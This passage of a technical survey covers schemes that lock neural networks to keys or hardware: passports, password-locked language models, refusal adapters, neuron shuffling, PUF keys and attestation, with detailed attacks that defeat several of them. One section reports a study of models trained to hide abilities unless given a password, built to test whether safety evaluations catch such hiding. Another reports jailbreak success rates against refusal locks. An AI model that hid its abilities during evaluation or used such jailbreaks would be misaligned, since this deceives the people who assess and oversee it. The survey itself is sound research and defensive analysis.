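$$\gamma = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\gamma), \qquad \beta = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\beta)$$

The star means sliding the filter over the passport, as the layer does with a picture, and Avg averages the results. If the layer normally outputs $X$, it now outputs $\gamma X + \beta$.

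Suppose a filter is a single weight of 0.5 and the passport for the scale contains 4, −2, 1 and 1. The filter turns these into 2, −1, 0.5 and 0.5, and their average, 0.5, is the scale. A false passport with −4, 2, −1 and −1 gives a scale of −0.5, which reverses the sign of the whole channel. During training, the owner also pushes each scale to be clearly positive or clearly negative according to a chosen string of bits, so that the signs encode a message, such as the owner's name.

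Fan and colleagues describe three ways of using passports. In two of them, customers receive an ordinary network and the owner keeps the passport to prove ownership in court. Only the third is a lock, because customers need the passport whenever they run the model. This third method makes the model about 10% slower. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with genuine passports reached 94.62% accuracy, compared with 94.85% for an ordinary one, and random passports reduced accuracy to about 10%.

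Partly correct passports did much better than random ones. In one test, accuracy was 90.89% when the signs in an AlexNet layer spelled "this is an example signature", and still 82.83% when they spelled a garbled but recognisable version.

Fan and colleagues also tested an attacker who had all the original training data and searched for the scales and shifts while keeping the other weights fixed. This restored AlexNet to at most 84% on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 to at most 70%. They count these results as successful defences because a forger in court has to match the original accuracy, though 84% may well be enough for a pirate. They set the permitted accuracy gap at 3 points for AlexNet and 20 for ResNet-18 after seeing the results.

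MaungMaung and Kiya use the 70% figure to argue that their own lock is stronger, since their search brought inversion up to only 37.44%. The comparison is unfair to passports because the attacker in the passport test had the full training set and could use gradients, while MaungMaung and Kiya's attacker could only swap pairs of key bits.

### Forging a passport that works

In the last convolutional layer of that AlexNet, each of the two passports contains 16,384 numbers, but the layer uses them only to compute 256 scales and 256 shifts. A pirate who finds 512 suitable numbers can therefore do without the passports, and many different sets work equally well.

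The obstacle is that scales rarely change sign during training. A scale that starts at 1 but should be −1 has to pass through zero, where its channel contributes nothing, and it tends to get stuck on the way. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that gets around this. The attacker has the weights but not the passports, and can tell where the passport layers are because their scales and shifts are missing from the file.

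1. The attacker puts an ordinary scale and shift in place of each passport layer, starting with scales of 1 and shifts of 0.
2. After the scales of each layer, the attacker inserts a small network with two layers. It takes all the layer's scales together and computes a correction to each of them.
3. The attacker trains the scales, the shifts and the small networks on a few labelled pictures, and leaves the original weights alone.

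The small networks give training more ways to move a scale across zero. Their output doesn't depend on the picture, so after training the attacker can save the corrected scales and discard the networks.

With 5,000 pictures, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack restored an AlexNet with five passport layers to 88.20% accuracy, compared with 88.88% with the genuine passports. About 80% of the signs differed from the owner's, so the forger had not rediscovered the original. A ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers reached 92.11%, compared with 94.81% with the genuine passports.

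The attack still worked with much less data. On another AlexNet, which scored 90.20% with genuine passports, it reached 84.22% with 1,000 pictures, but only 64.82% without the small networks. The pictures don't have to come from the owner's training set. Chen and colleagues trained a locked ResNet-18 on 40,000 pictures and gave the attacker 10,000 others. The attack reached 92.17% accuracy, compared with 93.12% for the original. With 2,000 pictures, it reached 85.67%.

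They summarise the gap as less than 2%, but it was larger on harder tasks. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, a ResNet-18 with ten passport layers reached 47.85%, compared with 55.43% with the genuine passports. A direct search for the scales and shifts did worse, reaching 24.93%.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues suggest putting the passport layers at random places determined by a secret key, or applying the passport to the values passing through the network instead of the weights. The first idea seems unlikely to work, because an attacker who doesn't know which layers have passports can retrain the scales and shifts of every layer, and these are still few compared with the weights.

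### Language models with a password

With a language model, the key can be a word in the prompt. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), to study safety testing rather than to prevent piracy. Developers test language models for dangerous abilities before release, but a model may have an ability that it doesn't show when simply asked. They can then fine-tune the model on the task to see whether the ability appears. To find out how well this works, the researchers needed models with abilities they knew were hidden.

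They trained a capable model on two kinds of example, so that it learned to give the answers of a strong model when the prompt contained the password and to imitate those of a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, they locked a Deepseek model with seven billion weights so that without the password it wrote code as badly as Pythia-1B, which has one billion. They did the same for mathematics, for explaining mistakes in code and for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

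They then tried to restore the abilities without the password by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to restore most of the lost performance, and going from 4 demonstrations to 512 added little. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Performance on the code explanations improved quickly but stayed well below what the model achieved with the password.

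Using several passwords added little protection. Greenblatt and colleagues gave each group of problems its own password, then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from just one group. This usually unlocked the other groups too, although the results on MMLU varied by subject. If an owner sells several abilities under separate passwords, a customer who unlocks one by training will therefore probably unlock most of the others.

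A pirate may not need good demonstrations. On tasks where a program could check the answers, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on its own correct answers. This restored most of the performance on code. It worked much less well on mathematics, because a model that imitates Pythia-1B hardly ever solves a problem and so has few correct answers to learn from. Demonstrations from a mediocre model also restored only part of the ability.

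The password lock is far easier to undo by training than the image locks. AprilPyone and Kiya's network with 4 × 4 blocks reached only 45.46% accuracy after fine-tuning under a wrong key on 1,000 pictures. It had learned to read pictures only in the order set by its own key, so it had to learn the new order from those examples. The language model reads the same text with and without the password and already has the skill in its weights, so training only has to change when the model uses that skill.

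Greenblatt and colleagues checked whether the lock was weak only because they had added it at the end of training. They trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, on a toy task of applying simple functions to four numbers. These models took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, which was still a small number. The experiments show that retraining on a few demonstrations can recover an ability hidden behind a trigger, but they didn't test locks designed to resist retraining.

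### Locking features without a shared secret

Passwords have a simpler weakness for a company that sells access, because customers can share them. In *Locket*, He, Duddu and Asokan (2025) consider a chatbot provider that wants to sell features such as mathematics or database queries separately. The model stays on the provider's servers, and customers can only send prompts. The provider already identifies each customer by their login, so customers don't need a secret.

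Locket starts from a normal model with all its abilities. For each feature, the provider trains an adapter, a small set of changes to the weights that makes the model refuse requests for that feature. When a customer logs in, the server attaches the adapters for everything the customer has not paid for. Each adapter is less than 2% of the model's size, and attaching one takes about a second. Locket needs four adapters to lock four features, while a provider that kept a separate model for every combination of locked features would need 15 models.

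Adding several adapters together caused trouble at first. Each one pushes the model towards refusing, and the combined push was so strong that the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry". He and colleagues solved this by limiting the size of the combined change. If $\Delta W_i$ is the change that adapter $i$ makes to a layer, they scale down the sum $\Delta W$ until

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert \leq \tau \max_i \lVert \Delta W_i \rVert$$

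Here the double bars denote the most that a change can amplify any signal, and $\tau$ is a number up to 1. A value of 0.8 works well in the paper's main example. The combined change is then never stronger than the strongest single adapter.

In the main tests, the models refused every request for a locked feature, and their scores on the other features fell by at most 7 points. The largest losses occurred where features overlap. Locking MMLU, which includes mathematics questions, lowered one model's mathematics score from 28% to 22%. Password locks were less effective with several features. When He and colleagues used passwords to lock both mathematics and database queries in one model, the model still solved 35% of the mathematics problems without the password, compared with 40% before locking.

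He and colleagues also attacked both kinds of lock with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a refusal. The strongest attack got an answer from the password-locked models in 68% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and feature, and from Locket in 3% to 5%. Part of the difference comes from training. While training each of Locket's adapters, He and colleagues disturbed the model's internal values in the way most likely to produce an answer, and taught it to refuse anyway. The password locks had no such training, and Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that theirs were not built to resist jailbreaks. The test counted an attack as successful if the reply lacked words such as "sorry", whether or not the answer was correct.

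Locket avoids the shared secret but does not protect the model file against theft. The original model remains complete on the provider's server, and only the adapters restrict it. Someone who copies the model without the adapters gets every feature without a key.

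## Shuffling internal values: locks for language models

A provider whose customers run a language model on their own hardware needs a lock that works on the weight file, since it can't rely on a server to attach adapters. Flipping the signs of neurons, as HPNN does, barely harms a large language model. In December 2025, Li and colleagues proposed LLA, which instead shuffles a few thousand values inside the model and stores the correct order in the accelerator.

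### Why sign flips do so little

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of a few thousand numbers. Most current models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which lets a token take in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the token's list instead of replacing it.

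The feed-forward part is a small network of its own. In one model that Li and colleagues locked, a first weight matrix expands a token's 4,096 numbers to 16,384. An activation function $\sigma$ acts on each of these, and a second matrix shrinks the list back to 4,096:

$$Y = \sigma(X W_{\mathrm{up}})\, W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

Each of the 16,384 values in the middle is the output of one neuron.

Most of these neurons matter little. Li and colleagues cite one study in which removing a quarter of the layers of Llama2-13B reduced its performance only slightly, and another in which over 95% of the feed-forward neurons in OPT-175B were inactive during use. Inactivity is at best a partial explanation for why the model survives sign flips, because a flip turns an inactive ReLU neuron on. The model probably survives because each block only adds to a list of values that already carries most of the information,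 so a few hundred wrong values have little effect among thousands of right ones.

A few values in a large language model matter far more than the rest. These outliers are much larger than the values around them. They usually appear in the second block, stay at the same positions in later blocks, and fade towards the end. In Llama-7B, suppressing the six largest outliers did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. A lock that picks its neurons without regard to outliers will probably miss nearly all the important ones.

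### Finding the outliers and spreading them out

LLA locks a trained model without further training. It locks only the first block in which outliers appear. If it locked a later block instead, an attacker could look up the positions of the outliers in an earlier, unlocked one.

The owner feeds random inputs through the model and notes which of the block's output numbers are on average more than five times as large as the rest. Each neuron $j$ then gets a score for how strongly it drives these outputs:

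$$s_j = \bar{u}_j \sum_{i \in O} |W^{\mathrm{down}}_{j,i}|$$

Here $\bar{u}_j$ is the average size of the neuron's output and $O$ is the set of outlier positions. A neuron with an average output of 10 and weights of 0.5 and −0.3 to two outlier positions scores 8. The owner locks the neurons with the highest scores.

Shuffling these neurons directly would ruin the model, but an attacker could undo most of the damage. They could mute the locked neurons one at a time, see which few matter, and try every order of those few. LLA therefore first mixes the locked values so that each one carries a share of every outlier. It does this with a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to one another. Scaled by $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ values, the matrix acts as a rotation, which another multiplication can undo exactly. For four values it is

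$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose four locked neurons output 8, 2, 0 and 0. The rotation turns these into 5, 3, 5 and 3, which removes the outlier, 8. If a wrong key swaps the first two rotated values, undoing the rotation gives 8, 0, 0 and −2. The outlier returns because the first output depends only on the sum of the four rotated values, which no shuffle can change.

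LLA prevents this by also flipping the signs of randomly chosen columns of the matrix. If it flips the second column, the rotated values are 5, −3, 5 and 3. After the same wrong swap, undoing the flip and the rotation gives 0, 2, −8 and 0. The outlier now has the wrong sign and comes from the wrong neuron.

The full computation is

$$Y = \sigma(X \tilde{W}_{\mathrm{up}})\, R\, K\, \tilde{W}_{\mathrm{down}}$$

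where $R$ is the rotation and $K$ is the shuffle. The owner folds the inverses of both into the second weight matrix, $\tilde{W}_{\mathrm{down}}$, so they cancel out under the right key. The first matrix, $\tilde{W}_{\mathrm{up}}$, only has its columns rearranged to put the locked neurons at the front. The pirate's file contains everything in this formula except $K$.

### Fifty-six switches for sixteen values

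LLA divides the locked values into groups, usually of 16, and shuffles each group separately, so the chip doesn't need to produce every possible order of all the values. It shuffles each group with a Beneš network, a design from the 1960s for telephone exchanges. The network consists of small switches with two inputs and two outputs. One key bit per switch determines whether it passes its two signals straight through or swaps them. For 16 values, the network has seven columns of eight switches, or 56 in all.

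This is 3.5 key bits per neuron, so 2,048 neurons need 7,168 bits. Each group of four needs only six switches, or 1.5 bits per neuron, but these smaller groups were easier to attack.

The key is longer than the secret order it encodes. Sixteen values have about $2.1 \times 10^{13}$ possible orders, or 44 bits, while 56 switches have $7.2 \times 10^{16}$ settings, so on average over 3,000 settings produce the same order. For 2,048 neurons, this leaves about 5,700 bits, still far too many to guess.

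The switches sit at the output of the accelerator's systolic array. They pass values through unchanged except during the step that involves $K$, when a trigger activates the key. Results leave a systolic array at slightly different times, so the unit delays the early ones until all the values in a group can reach the switches together. If the array builds up a result in several rounds, the unit applies the same shuffle to each partial result. This works because shuffling two lists in the same way and then adding them gives the same result as adding them first and shuffling the sum.

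The rotation probably accounts for most of the extra computation. Rotating 2,048 values takes about 4.2 million multiplications per token, while a model with 4 to 8 billion weights does roughly one per weight. That fits the reported overhead of less than 0.1%. The number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of values, so rotating 8,192 values would add around 1%.

### Tests on four models

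Li and colleagues locked four models from the Minitron family, two with about 4 billion parameters and two with about 8 billion. Unlocked, these models answer between 54.6% and 65.2% of MMLU's multiple-choice questions correctly. They locked between 256 and 8,192 neurons and averaged the results over ten random keys. HPNN caused only slight damage in most configurations, whereas LLA made all four models unusable in every configuration.

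The comparison doesn't show that shuffling does more damage than flipping signs, because HPNN also used different neurons. A second experiment separated these factors by changing one part of LLA at a time. It tested 100 random keys on one of the larger models.

| Version of the lock | Effect of random keys |
|---|---|
| Block not chosen for its outliers | Little damage |
| Neurons not chosen for their outliers | Little damage |
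| No rotation | Some keys left the model working fairly well |
| Sign flips instead of shuffling | Every key did serious damage |
| Complete LLA | Every key did serious damage |

Sign flips can therefore disable a large language model if the owner puts them on the right neurons and rotates the values first. HPNN failed mainly because of where it put the flips. Shuffling is still useful because an attacker can recover sign flips more easily than a shuffle by training the key.

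For the shuffle, the researchers adapted this attack to search for the order directly and ignore the switches. They replaced each group's order with a table of adjustable numbers representing how strongly each input position contributes to each output position. They then trained the table until the locked model's predictions matched an unlocked model's, and used the largest number in each column to determine the final order. They gave each attempt 7,200 seconds on a workstation with one graphics card and reported the best of three.

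With 256 locked neurons, the attack put at most 86% of them back in their original places. With 8,192, it restored at most 38%. Random guessing would get about 6% right, since each value has 16 possible places. A genetic algorithm consistently did worse than this attack, and so did attackers without an unlocked model.

These results are encouraging, but the attack ran for only two hours, and a pirate who wants a model that cost millions to train could run the search for weeks on many machines. The 38% also shows that training finds a useful signal even with the longest key. Li and colleagues expect larger models to be harder to attack because they have more outliers, but tested none above 8 billion parameters.

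The LLA paper argues that the scheme resists other attacks, but it reports no experiments testing this. It argues that retraining under a fixed wrong key should require more resources than training a new model. It also argues that the geometric attack on HPNN fails here, both because the layer is wide and because the rotation ties the key bits together. Finally, it argues that timing and power use don't leak the key, because the chip performs the same steps whatever the key is.

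They concede that a pirate with enough computing power might use an unlocked model's answers to train a replacement for the whole locked block. This may take less computing power than expected, because with 2,048 locked neurons in one of the smaller models, the shuffle affects only 2,048 rows of 3,072 weights, or about 6.3 million out of 4 billion. They also say LLA works less well on very small models, which lack strong outliers.

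### Matching values and weights

As with shuffled pixels, anyone who sees a list of values before and after the shuffle can match them up. The pirate can calculate LLA's values before the shuffle, because the earlier blocks in the file are unlocked. If the pirate could also read the block's output on a licensed device, one token would probably reveal the key. With 2,048 locked neurons, the output gives at least 3,072 linear equations for the 2,048 shuffled values. The pirate could solve these equations and match the solutions to the values calculated earlier. The accelerator therefore has to keep its intermediate results hidden. That seems feasible for a single token, whose 4,096 numbers take up only 8 kilobytes at 16 bits each.

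Using a new shuffle for every query doesn't necessarily help. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, attacked cloud services that send shuffled intermediate values to the customer's computer so that it can do part of the work. Designers of these services had argued that a list of 100 values has more than $10^{157}$ possible orders. The attackers made queries whose internal values were almost the same, and matched each number in one list to the closest number in another. They never learned the original order, but they could put all the lists into one common order and then solve for the weights. On two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, the queries cost about a dollar.

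As with Chaotic Weights, an attacker can also recover the order from the weights if the owner started from a public model. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied locks that run most of a model on an ordinary graphics card and unlock it in a protected area of the processor. One lock, TransLinkGuard, shuffles the weights. The attackers matched each shuffled column to the public one closest to it in direction, then retrained the result on less than 1% of the training data.

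The attack was tested on ten combinations of a model and a task, with language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and one image model. It reached an average accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 91.1% for an attacker who had the unprotected model. Retraining the shuffled weights without matching them first gave 41.0%, and retraining the public model gave 62.5%. Other locks that rescaled the columns or added simple patterns to them were no better at stopping the attack.

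Zhou and colleagues propose mixing columns so that none resembles a public one. This reduced the attacker's average accuracy to 62.2%, but they tested it only against the existing attack, not one adapted to the new lock.

LLA also mixes its values, but the mixing isn't secret. A pirate could apply the rotation in the file to the public model's weights and compare the result with the locked weights row by row, with only 16 candidates for each row. Nobody seems to have tried this on LLA, but it should still worry owners, because one of LLA's advantages is that it can lock existing models, and many companies build theirs by fine-tuning a public one. Owners who train from scratch don't have this problem.

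### Why nobody else's model may run on the chip

Anyone who could choose the inputs to LLA's locking unit could recover its key. A pirate could load a model that sends the numbers 1 to 16 into each group and read off the order in which they come out. One run would reveal the whole key. LLA's security therefore depends on the assumption that nobody can run unauthorised models on the chip. As with HPNN, one key is meant to unlock all the owner's present and future models, so a leak would expose all of them.

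Adding noise to the values is not a safe alternative if the noise is precomputed to save time. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) examined a version of TransLinkGuard in which the protected area adds random numbers to a list of values and shuffles it before sending it to the graphics card. The protected area later subtracts the effect of the noise, which is slow to compute. With fresh noise each time, Llama-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token. Combining a few stored noise patterns in random proportions reduced this to 3.6 seconds.

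The shortcut makes the noise predictable. With ten stored patterns, the attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker sends lists of zeros. What comes back is pure noise, and slightly more than ten samples are enough to work out every combination the patterns can produce.
2. From these samples the attacker builds a filter that removes any such noise.
3. The attacker sends a list with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, filters the result and sees where the 1 has gone. Repeating this for every position reveals the whole order.

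Attacking one layer of Llama-3 8B, with 14,336 values, took 14,346 queries and about six minutes. A layer of a model with 405 billion parameters took about 100 minutes. The attackers' copy of the smaller model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test and ran 13 times as fast as the protected version. Storing more noise patterns only made the attack take proportionally longer.

### A public model with locked abilities

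*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (June 2026) uses shuffling to let a developer publish a language model while reserving a sensitive ability, such as advanced virology, for approved users. The paper's Tiered Language Models work normally without a key, but a user who has the key can rearrange about 5% of the weights to get a more capable model.

The key is a list of swaps between layers. Each swap exchanges either two feed-forward neurons, along with all their weights, or two attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a block. For the smaller of the two test models, which has 180 million parameters, the key consists of 878 neuron swaps and two head swaps. It could in principle fit into about 6 kilobytes, whereas an adapter that adds the same ability takes up 3 megabytes.

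A developer can't just apply such a key to an existing model. Random swaps involving 5% of the weights of Qwen-3-8B seriously damaged it, lowering its MMLU score from 74.7% to 50.8%, though that is still about twice what guessing would score on four-option questions. To get two working models from one set of weights, the developer has to train for both arrangements from the start.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from ordinary English text in both arrangements. Training in the keyed arrangement updates all the weights, while training in the public arrangement updates only those the key doesn't move. The public model therefore learns not to rely on the movable weights, which matters when the developer changes them later.

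In the second stage, the developer freezes the other 95% of the weights and trains the movable ones in the keyed arrangement on private data. A penalty keeps the public model's behaviour from changing:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{private}} + \beta\, \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{public}}$$

The first term is the keyed model's error on the private data. The second term, weighted by $\beta$ (usually 0.1), measures how far the public model's predictions on ordinary text have moved since this stage began.

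The researchers tested three kinds of private ability. They taught a 650-million-parameter model Spanish, and only the keyed arrangement got better at predicting Spanish text. Both arrangements stayed about as good at English as before. They taught the larger model to follow instructions and had another language model judge the answers. The keyed arrangement's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85%, while the public one's fell to about 15%. They had the smaller model memorise 400 invented biographies, and it recalled all the tested facts with the key and none without it.

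The lock adds little computation to training. The smaller model needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary one to become equally good at English. Training the keyed arrangement at every step would double the computation, but training it at every twentieth step was enough and added about 5%. The developer can also use several keys. With three, the smaller model learned German, Turkish and Spanish in turn, and each level of access included the languages of the levels below.

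### Attacks on the tiers

All three security tests used the biographies. In the first, an attacker without the key retrained the public model on half of them to see whether it would then recall the other half. The model learned the first half perfectly but recalled none of the second, even after 100 passes through the data. The researchers contrast this with password-locked models, which a few demonstrations can unlock.

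The contrast is weaker than it looks because the biographies are random and unrelated, so learning one person's salary doesn't help a model predict another's. Practicing a skill on some examples helps with others, and the demonstrations that unlocked the password-locked models restored skills. A fairer test would retrain the public model on a little Spanish and check whether it improves faster than a model that has never learned the language. An attacker with plenty of examples can teach the public model the skill from scratch, so the lock protects best where the private data are rare.

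The second test gave the attacker part of the key. With up to 90% of the swaps in place, the model recalled almost nothing, and its recall rose steeply only after that. This is reassuring for a developer worried about a partial leak, but it doesn't show that an attacker searching for the key would get no feedback, because recall of exact facts is a coarse measure. The first stage also trains the keyed arrangement on English, so correct swaps might slightly improve the model's predictions of ordinary text before recall rises.

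In the third test, the researchers looked for the movable neurons in the published file. After private training, these neurons tend to have smaller weights than their neighbours. An attacker who knew how many to look for could identify a little over half of them, with about as many false alarms as misses. The attacker would still have to work out which neurons swap with each other.

The paper doesn't prove that the method is secure, and more systematic searches for the swaps are among the attacks it lists as untested. It also leaves open whether the method works on models of the size companies release. Approved users run the model on ordinary computers, so they hold the key in readable form. If one of them posts the key online, it will unlock every copy of the published file, and the developer can't recall those copies.

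### Scrambling the last list of numbers

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, also from December 2025, scrambles the model's final internal values, just before the model uses them to predict the next token. The method fine-tunes the model to answer when the prompt starts with a key and to output a fixed "block" marker otherwise. A small program then rearranges the values, flips some signs and reflects the result, using a transformation that changes with every request. If the request has the right key, the program also applies the inverse, which cancels the scrambling.

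The tests used about 20 examples per task on two models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Without the key, the models got nothing right, partly because the serving program returns the block marker without running the model. With the key, the larger model solved 66.7% of school mathematics problems, down from 94.4% before the lock, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few problems. The scrambling program slowed both models by about 40%.

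K-OTG assumes that attackers can only send prompts and that nobody removes the scrambling program. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, likewise focus on attackers who reach the model only through a server, where a key in the prompt selects the adapter that answers. A thief who copies K-OTG's model file can run it without the scrambling program. The only remaining protection is then the model's tendency to answer with the block marker, and Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments suggest that a little fine-tuning would remove it.

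## Where the key is kept and how a model is tied to a device

Every lock that keeps its key in hardware depends on the user being unable to read the key. This is hard to guarantee when the user owns the device and can open and study it for as long as they like. A pirate who reads an HPNN or LLA key can apply it to the weight file once and then run the model on any computer.

### Memory, security chips and PUFs

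Tamper-resistant memory holds the key even when the device is off, so a laboratory that gets past the protection has plenty of time to read it. A Trusted Platform Module stores the key in a separate security chip. That chip is far too slow to run a neural network, so it has to send the key bits to the accelerator, and a thief may be able to tap the connection. A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives the key each time the device starts, so there is no stored key to read while the power is off. Once the PUF has produced the key, though, the device must hide it like any other secret.

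If all devices share one key, a leak from any of them exposes the file on all the others. With HPNN and LLA, it also exposes the owner's later models. If each device has its own key, a leaked key is useless elsewhere, so customers can't share a licence, and the owner can protect future models by no longer sending updates to the device the key came from. But the model is the same on every device, so separate keys do little to protect it once a pirate has read one device's key, decrypted that copy and published the plain weights.

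The model's owner usually has to prepare a separate file for each device. SCCH's *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024) does this for factory machines, using a PUF key to tie the encrypted weights to one machine. *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) describes an earlier scheme that uses PUFs to scramble image networks so that customers pay per device.

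### A stable key from noisy memory

Static memory (SRAM), the fast memory in nearly every chip, can serve as a PUF without extra hardware. Each cell is a pair of small circuits that hold each other in one of two states. When the power comes on, the cell settles at 0 or 1, usually depending on tiny differences between its transistors. The resulting pattern of 0s and 1s differs from chip to chip and mostly repeats each time the same chip starts.

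A few cells come up differently each time, and even one wrong bit would spoil a key. The standard remedy is a fuzzy extractor, which corrects the errors with the help of some public data. A simple version uses five cells for each key bit:

1. In the factory, five cells read 10110, and the manufacturer picks a random key bit, say 1. The manufacturer writes the bit five times, as 11111, and stores the XOR of the two strings, 01001, in ordinary memory.
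2. Later, the third cell comes up wrong and the device reads 10010. The XOR with the stored string is 11011.
3. Most of these digits are 1, so the key bit is 1.

The stored string doesn't reveal the key bit. It would also be 01001 if the cells had read 01001 and the key bit were 0, which is just as likely if the cells don't favour either value. If each cell has a 5% chance of coming up wrong, a 128-bit key fails about one time in seven with five cells per bit. With eleven cells per bit, it fails about one time in 1,350 and uses only 176 bytes of memory.

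### One set of weights, several tasks

*RBNN* combines such a key with a binary network whose weights can perform several tasks. Each task has its own key, from which a generator computes an order for the weights in every layer. During training, the owner puts the weights in the order for one task, trains on a batch of its examples, then switches to the next task. The weights gradually come to work in all of these orders.

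This saves memory because the device stores one network instead of several. In one test with six image tasks, the shared network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0%, compared with 86.8% for a network trained on that task alone. On CIFAR-100 it was 55.0%, compared with 55.9%. The provider can include a simple task as a free trial and sell the keys for the other tasks.

To tie a purchase to a device, the device computes the task key from a user key, which the customer buys, and its own PUF key:

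$$k_{\mathrm{task}} = k_{\mathrm{user}} \oplus k_{\mathrm{PUF}}$$

Suppose the task key is 1011. A device whose PUF gives 0110 needs the user key 1101, and a device whose PUF gives 1100 needs 0111. If the second device's owner uses the first device's key, 1101, the second device computes 0001 instead of 1011 and puts the weights in the wrong order. *RBNN* cites a figure of 44,082 clock cycles, or less than a millisecond, for deriving a 128-bit PUF key on a low-end microcontroller.

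However, this formula lets a customer who has bought two tasks help another customer, who has bought only the first, unlock the second. When the first customer XORs their two user keys, the PUF key cancels, leaving the XOR of the two task keys, which is the same on every device. Suppose the second task's key is 0010. The first customer then has the user keys 1101 and 0100, whose XOR is 1001. The other customer XORs 1001 with their own user key, 0111, and gets 1110, the user key that the provider would have sold them for the second task. The attack follows from the published formula and doesn't require reading a PUF. *RBNN* allows for other ways of combining the keys, and encrypting the task key with a standard cipher under the PUF key would avoid the problem.

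The task key is also the same on every device. A pirate who reads it from one device's memory can unlock the task on any computer, without a user key or a PUF.

### A good key in a weak lock

A PUF protects only the key's storage. In *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025) bypassed the PUF by attacking the lock itself, which swaps columns of binary weights according to a 256-bit key. They started with a key of all zeros, tried both values of each bit on 5,000 labelled digits, and kept the value that gave higher accuracy.

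The search recovered 85% of the key in about seven minutes and raised accuracy from 58.0% to 93.5%, compared with 96.5% for the original. Testing eight bits at a time took an hour and recovered 87%. Basak and colleagues used the same key for all three layers, so each bit has more effect. Separate keys would make the search longer and perhaps less reliable.

RBNN should resist this search better. Its key is the starting point for a random-number generator, so a key with one wrong bit produces completely different orders and scores no better than any other wrong key. Its designers didn't test any attacks on the key.

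### Checking a fingerprint before running the model

*DeepAttest* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) protects the device instead of the model. In its scenario, a device maker sells approved models for its hardware and wants to stop customers from running any others. Each device has a secret code, and the maker hides it in the weights of every model approved for that device. A protected area of the processor (the trusted execution environment) checks for the code before letting the model run.

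The maker first turns the code into a fingerprint by adding or subtracting secret vectors:

$$f = \pm u_1 \pm u_2 \pm \dots \pm u_v$$

The vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Each vector is added if its code bit is 1 and subtracted if it is 0, so the code 101 becomes $f = u_1 - u_2 + u_3$. The maker then retrains the model briefly, with a penalty on the difference between $f$ and $Xw$, where $w$ holds averaged weights from one layer and $X$ is a secret matrix. To check a model, the trusted area computes $Xw$ and takes its dot product with each vector. For $u_2$ the result is about −1, so the second bit is 0.

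The check runs when the model starts, when the operating system reports a change to the model's memory, and at regular intervals. A single wrong bit stops the model. Adding the fingerprint changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points on four image networks. Checking once per 100 images slowed processing by 7.2% on an Intel processor and 4.4% on a simulated graphics card.

Running the whole network in the trusted area would slow it down by an average factor of 12.34, according to Chen, Fu and colleagues in *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*. The trusted area they used had 128 megabytes of memory, less than the 189 megabytes a ResNet-101 takes up. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019), which studies phones and other Arm devices, warns that trusted areas can slow operations by orders of magnitude.

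Unlike a lock inside the computation, a fingerprint check leaves the marked weights usable, so a thief who copies them can run the model on any computer that doesn't perform the check. On the protected device, the defence depends entirely on one yes-or-no answer, and an attacker who can force a yes can run any model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that side-channel attacks on the trusted area could reveal the fingerprint, and that attackers might manipulate its timer.

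The two approaches could work well together. A fingerprint check could, for example, keep unauthorised models off an accelerator locked with LLA.

Language models are too large for the original method. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, put the secure memory of Arm's TrustZone at 10 to 32 megabytes. They hide a separate mark in each layer's output and check only a few randomly chosen layers at a time. If an attacker has altered $t$ of $M$ layers and each round checks $k$, the chance of escaping $r$ rounds is

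$$\left(\binom{M-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{M}{k}\right)^r$$

where each bracket counts the ways of choosing $k$ layers. With 32 layers, one of them altered, and four checked per round, the attacker escapes a single round 87.5% of the time but 20 rounds only 7% of the time. Someone who replaces the whole model fails the first check.

### Soft locks that depend on efficient hardware

Eleanor Clifford and colleagues designed the methods in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* for devices that may have no root of trust. Their soft locks rely on chips supporting different shortcuts. Some chips run faster when many weights are zero, and some handle number formats that others lack. The owner trains the model to fail when someone applies a forbidden shortcut.

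For pruning, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(p_1) + \lambda\,(\varepsilon - \mathcal{L}(p_2))^2$$

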